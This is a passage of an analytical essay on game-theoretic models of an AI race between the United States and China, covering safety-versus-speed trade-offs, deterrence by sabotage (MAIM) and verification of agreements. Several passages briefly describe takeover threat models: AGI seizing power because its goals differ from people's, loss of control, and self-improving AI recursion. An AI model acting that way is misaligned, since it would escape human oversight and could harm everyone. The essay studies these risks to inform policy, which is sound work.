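- Enmity (e) is how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

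Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Skipping all safety work adds 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain that way. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can respond in two ways:

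1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so this choice is worth s(1 − e).
2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, so this choice is worth about s − Δ.

Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

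s = min(1, Δ/e),

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for this case. A few examples show how it works:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

With full enmity, the follower prefers any chance of winning to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to be fast enough to beat a rival that takes no precautions at all. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster as much as doubling the lead does, so a policy that doubled both would not change the danger. Strict export controls could have this effect if they lengthened the American lead but also convinced Beijing that the United States meant to use that lead against China.

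The enmity term in the formula measures the follower's enmity toward the leader. Fear of an American victory among China's leaders therefore limits American precautions, and talk of "global AI dominance" probably adds to that fear.

Applying the model to real countries requires knowing how long all the necessary safety work would take. If it would add 30 months to development, a six-month lead has a value of 0.2 in the model. If it would add ten years, roughly the delay in the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, the same lead has a value of 0.05, and with full enmity the chance of disaster is 95 per cent. If it would add only six months, the leader can do all of it and still win.

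In the model, a developer's room to take precautions depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, which may be in the same country. The top American companies are so close together that the model implies they have less room than the national lead suggests. A federal rule that held all of them to the same precautions would make the longer lead over China the one that mattered, so some domestic regulation could have the same effect on safety as a bigger lead.

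### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also tested what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability.
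- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own.
- Zero if no team knows any capability, including its own.

A team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut safety, while one that knows nothing has less to gain from the risk because it cannot tell whether cutting safety would make the difference. Lower enmity can change how the levels of information rank by risk, but complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With public information, full enmity and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

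This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to measure and publish the American lead, as CAISI does. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The model also assumes that what teams know is accurate, and false beliefs can be dangerous too. A leader who thinks its lead is half its true size will take half the precautions it could take and still win. Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China is further ahead than it appears could have this effect.

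The model's percentages are not forecasts. It treats every precaution as equally burdensome and equally useful, whereas a few easy ones may remove much of the danger. It assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that each team makes a single, final choice. It also leaves out theft of competitors' work, sabotage, treaties and laws. It is useful mainly for showing whether a change in the lead or in enmity pushes a developer toward more or less caution, which is enough to show that a larger lead is only one way to make a race safer.

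### When everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that countries would not stop racing however bad the possible disaster, because a disaster caused by either country would hurt both.

A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose that the first country to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. There is also a 50 per cent chance that the AGI ruins both countries, at a cost of 1,000 to each. A country that is sure its rival will deploy can compare two outcomes:

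- Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450.
- Coming second is worth −0.5 × 1,000 = −500.

Deploying first is better by 50, which is the expected value of the prize. The loss from ruin is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out however large it is. Both countries therefore hurry to deploy, although each would be better off if neither did. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational competitors deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. Smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

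The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival would wait, a country in this example gets −450 from deploying alone and 0 from waiting too, so the potential harm from ruin gives it a very good reason to wait. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, in which both sides can stably hold back once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. The RAND researchers model a choice made before a race starts, while Tan models a race already under way. The example is consistent with both models. A government that wrongly concluded that China was committed to racing, and acted on that belief, would move from the situation RAND describes towards the one Tan describes.

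Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. In a two-country race, each country counts only its own losses, so liability would have to reflect the harm to both. Liability could influence a company, but it is hard to see what court would collect damages from a government that had just gained a decisive advantage. Sharing the prize seems more promising between countries because it makes coming second less frightening, as lower enmity does in the older model.

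### The premises of a race to AGI

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is against the interests even of the country most likely to win it. By racing, they mean letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's main decisions about AI. A racing country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They find four premises behind this policy:

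1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
3. Other countries' security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing or probably will.

They first accept all four, and argue that a race would still be too dangerous. AGI might take power because its goals differ from people's, or its owners might use it to seize power. A rival might start a war to stop a country from getting AGI. Rapid change could set off one social breakdown after another, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do as they are told. Any of these could be about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the danger of AGI with the wrong goals. Preventing the others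 also requires laws, institutions and treaties, which take time to produce however fast AI improves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Abiri, respond to the argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study. They point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

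Critics of racing also question whether leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. If AI improves step by step, a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. Followers can stay close by copying or stealing models, and AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the fifth would stop a determined major state. An intelligence explosion could open a much wider gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

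A country that races because it expects others to race can cause them to do so. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race had begun, citing as evidence that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many developers released their model weights. Some of this evidence is weaker now that the US government has briefly barred foreigners from using particular American models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, which is the situation many American officials believe they are in.

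They summarise the argument with a game between two countries that each choose whether to race. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
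| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which a country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, while racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0 if the rival races. The dangers of a race and the doubts about its prize are therefore not enough to establish the conclusion. Cooperation must also be worth more than racing alone, so the argument depends heavily on whether countries can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have relied less on cooperation. Their second step lowers the payoff only when both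 countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that danger brought the payoff for racing alone below 3, mutual restraint would be stable without any bonus from cooperation.

### Losing, war and loss of control

Matthew Rendall joined Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to write *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which puts the argument in terms of international relations. It identifies three risks for a country that races: a rival could overtake it, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of superintelligent AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third is new, and losing control would be a defeat for both countries.

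Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race. They want the United States to work on AI safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into racing.

How likely is war? Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the usual reasons for racing make it a serious danger. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival with nuclear weapons would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, because superintelligence might let the United States destroy or block those weapons. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

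- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then the United States has little reason to race against it.
- The United States keeps the project secret. That would be hard, given the buildings, electricity and people involved.
- The rival thinks it can win. Then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal the project's results, but China has more reason to attack if it can't steal them.

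Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

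Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to the AGI goal, and only to people who expect AGI to bring a decisive military advantage. They accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who wants American companies to have the best chatbots and sell them around the world, but that person also cannot claim that the country might not survive a month's delay.

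Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung contributed to this paper and the two against racing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups of researchers would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, also expect rivals to resist a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a stable arrangement based on that resistance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a country would be deterred from trying to build superintelligence for itself because it would expect others to disable the project.

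MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a country acts before its rival finishes its AI project, whereas a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards. The country might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only as a last resort. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and build their own successors. Governments would tell one another what would make them act, and over time could add inspections.

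Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether governments would see the danger in time, and David Abecassis has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and that most projections allow months or years. They also think a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

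Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised the harder problem that a government may as well try to build superintelligence if the penalty is losing the project, since obeying the threat also means giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still push a country away from the most dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. That would make a race slower and perhaps safer, which is a weaker result than preventing one.

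Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might work for a while but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms could eventually let a country build dangerous AI without huge data centres that rivals could attack. If AI made computer systems very hard to hack, missile strikes might be the only threat left. A government that mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance could then start a war.

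MAIM also conflicts with part of the usual advice on protecting the American lead. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Stronger protection for model weights would keep dangerous models from criminals as well as from China, but it could also convince Beijing that it was about to lose its last chance to intervene. A government could try to protect the weights while leaving its data centres visible and above ground, but it is hard to know whether a rival would find that reassuring.

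The proposal weakens the argument against regulation in one respect. If a rival will sabotage any attempt to pull decisively ahead, the last months of a race are worth less to the leader than they seem, and so is the time saved by skipping safety tests.

### Whether an agreement could hold

All of these alternatives require knowing what a rival is doing. An arms control agreement has to let inspectors see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. The problem is easiest to solve when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not spread throughout the economy.

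Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites can see, and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They are too optimistic about telling projects apart. A company training its next commercial model and a government training a superintelligent one would buy similar chips and put up similar buildings. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and companies would be reluctant to show them. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could help. Satellites will help less if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

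Verification does not have to be perfect, however. Let *a* be what a country loses by racing when its rival holds back, and *b* what it loses by holding back when its rival races. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. So *a* is 8, *b* is 1, and a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival's chance of cooperating is more than one in nine. The payoffs in the bottom row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table give a threshold of one in three.

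These results depend on invented payoffs, and they change a lot for someone who fears Chinese domination more. If holding back alone is worth −30 instead of 0, *b* rises to 31 and the country needs to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman set *b* low because they think a race is likely to end in war or loss of control, which would be nearly as bad as domination. People who think a race would probably end well for the winner will want much stronger verification before accepting an agreement.

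Another of their examples shows how a cautious government might still choose to build. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will then build the system, even though doing so threatens everyone. An inspection regime that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even though China might still cheat.

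A country might also sign an agreement in good faith and defect later. Early in development, a country that cheats still has months or years of work left, so the other side can respond if it finds out. Near the end, the country might finish before anyone could react. Tan concludes that verification would slow a race during development but make it less stable in this "breakout" stage, and suggests prize-sharing as a remedy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add penalties such as severe economic sanctions, but concede that few people have worked out concrete ways to enforce an agreement with stakes this high.

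Supporters of racing also argue that if American developers slowed down first and China overtook them, the United States would have little to bargain with and Beijing would have less reason to accept limits. This is a good objection to a long unilateral halt but a weak one to negotiating now, since the United States is ahead in both models and chips. A country that is behind also keeps some bargaining power if it can steal or sabotage the leader's work, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

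Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a winning position could work only if several things go right. China must not attack while the United States is pulling ahead. The United States must then be able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and must still want a safety agreement once it no longer needs one. They doubt that the Trump administration would want one, saying it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence of concern, but its voluntary controls fall far short of an international safety regime.

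The country that is behind has its own reason to refuse a deal. An agreement that froze both countries in their current positions would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as a share of the benefits or access to more chips for civilian use. Those chips could help China catch up if the agreement failed, so offering them would be a real risk for the United States.

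Countries can take some useful steps without trust or a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet officers could not launch a weapon on their own, even if it did not believe Soviet promises. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason, since no country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. American researchers could publish a better way to detect deception in models whether or not China published anything in return.

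Even sharing safety techniques could strengthen a rival, because a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. A lock on a warhead, by contrast, does not make the warhead more powerful. Governments would therefore have to choose what to share. They could start with tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, which help a rival avoid an accident more than they help it build a stronger model.
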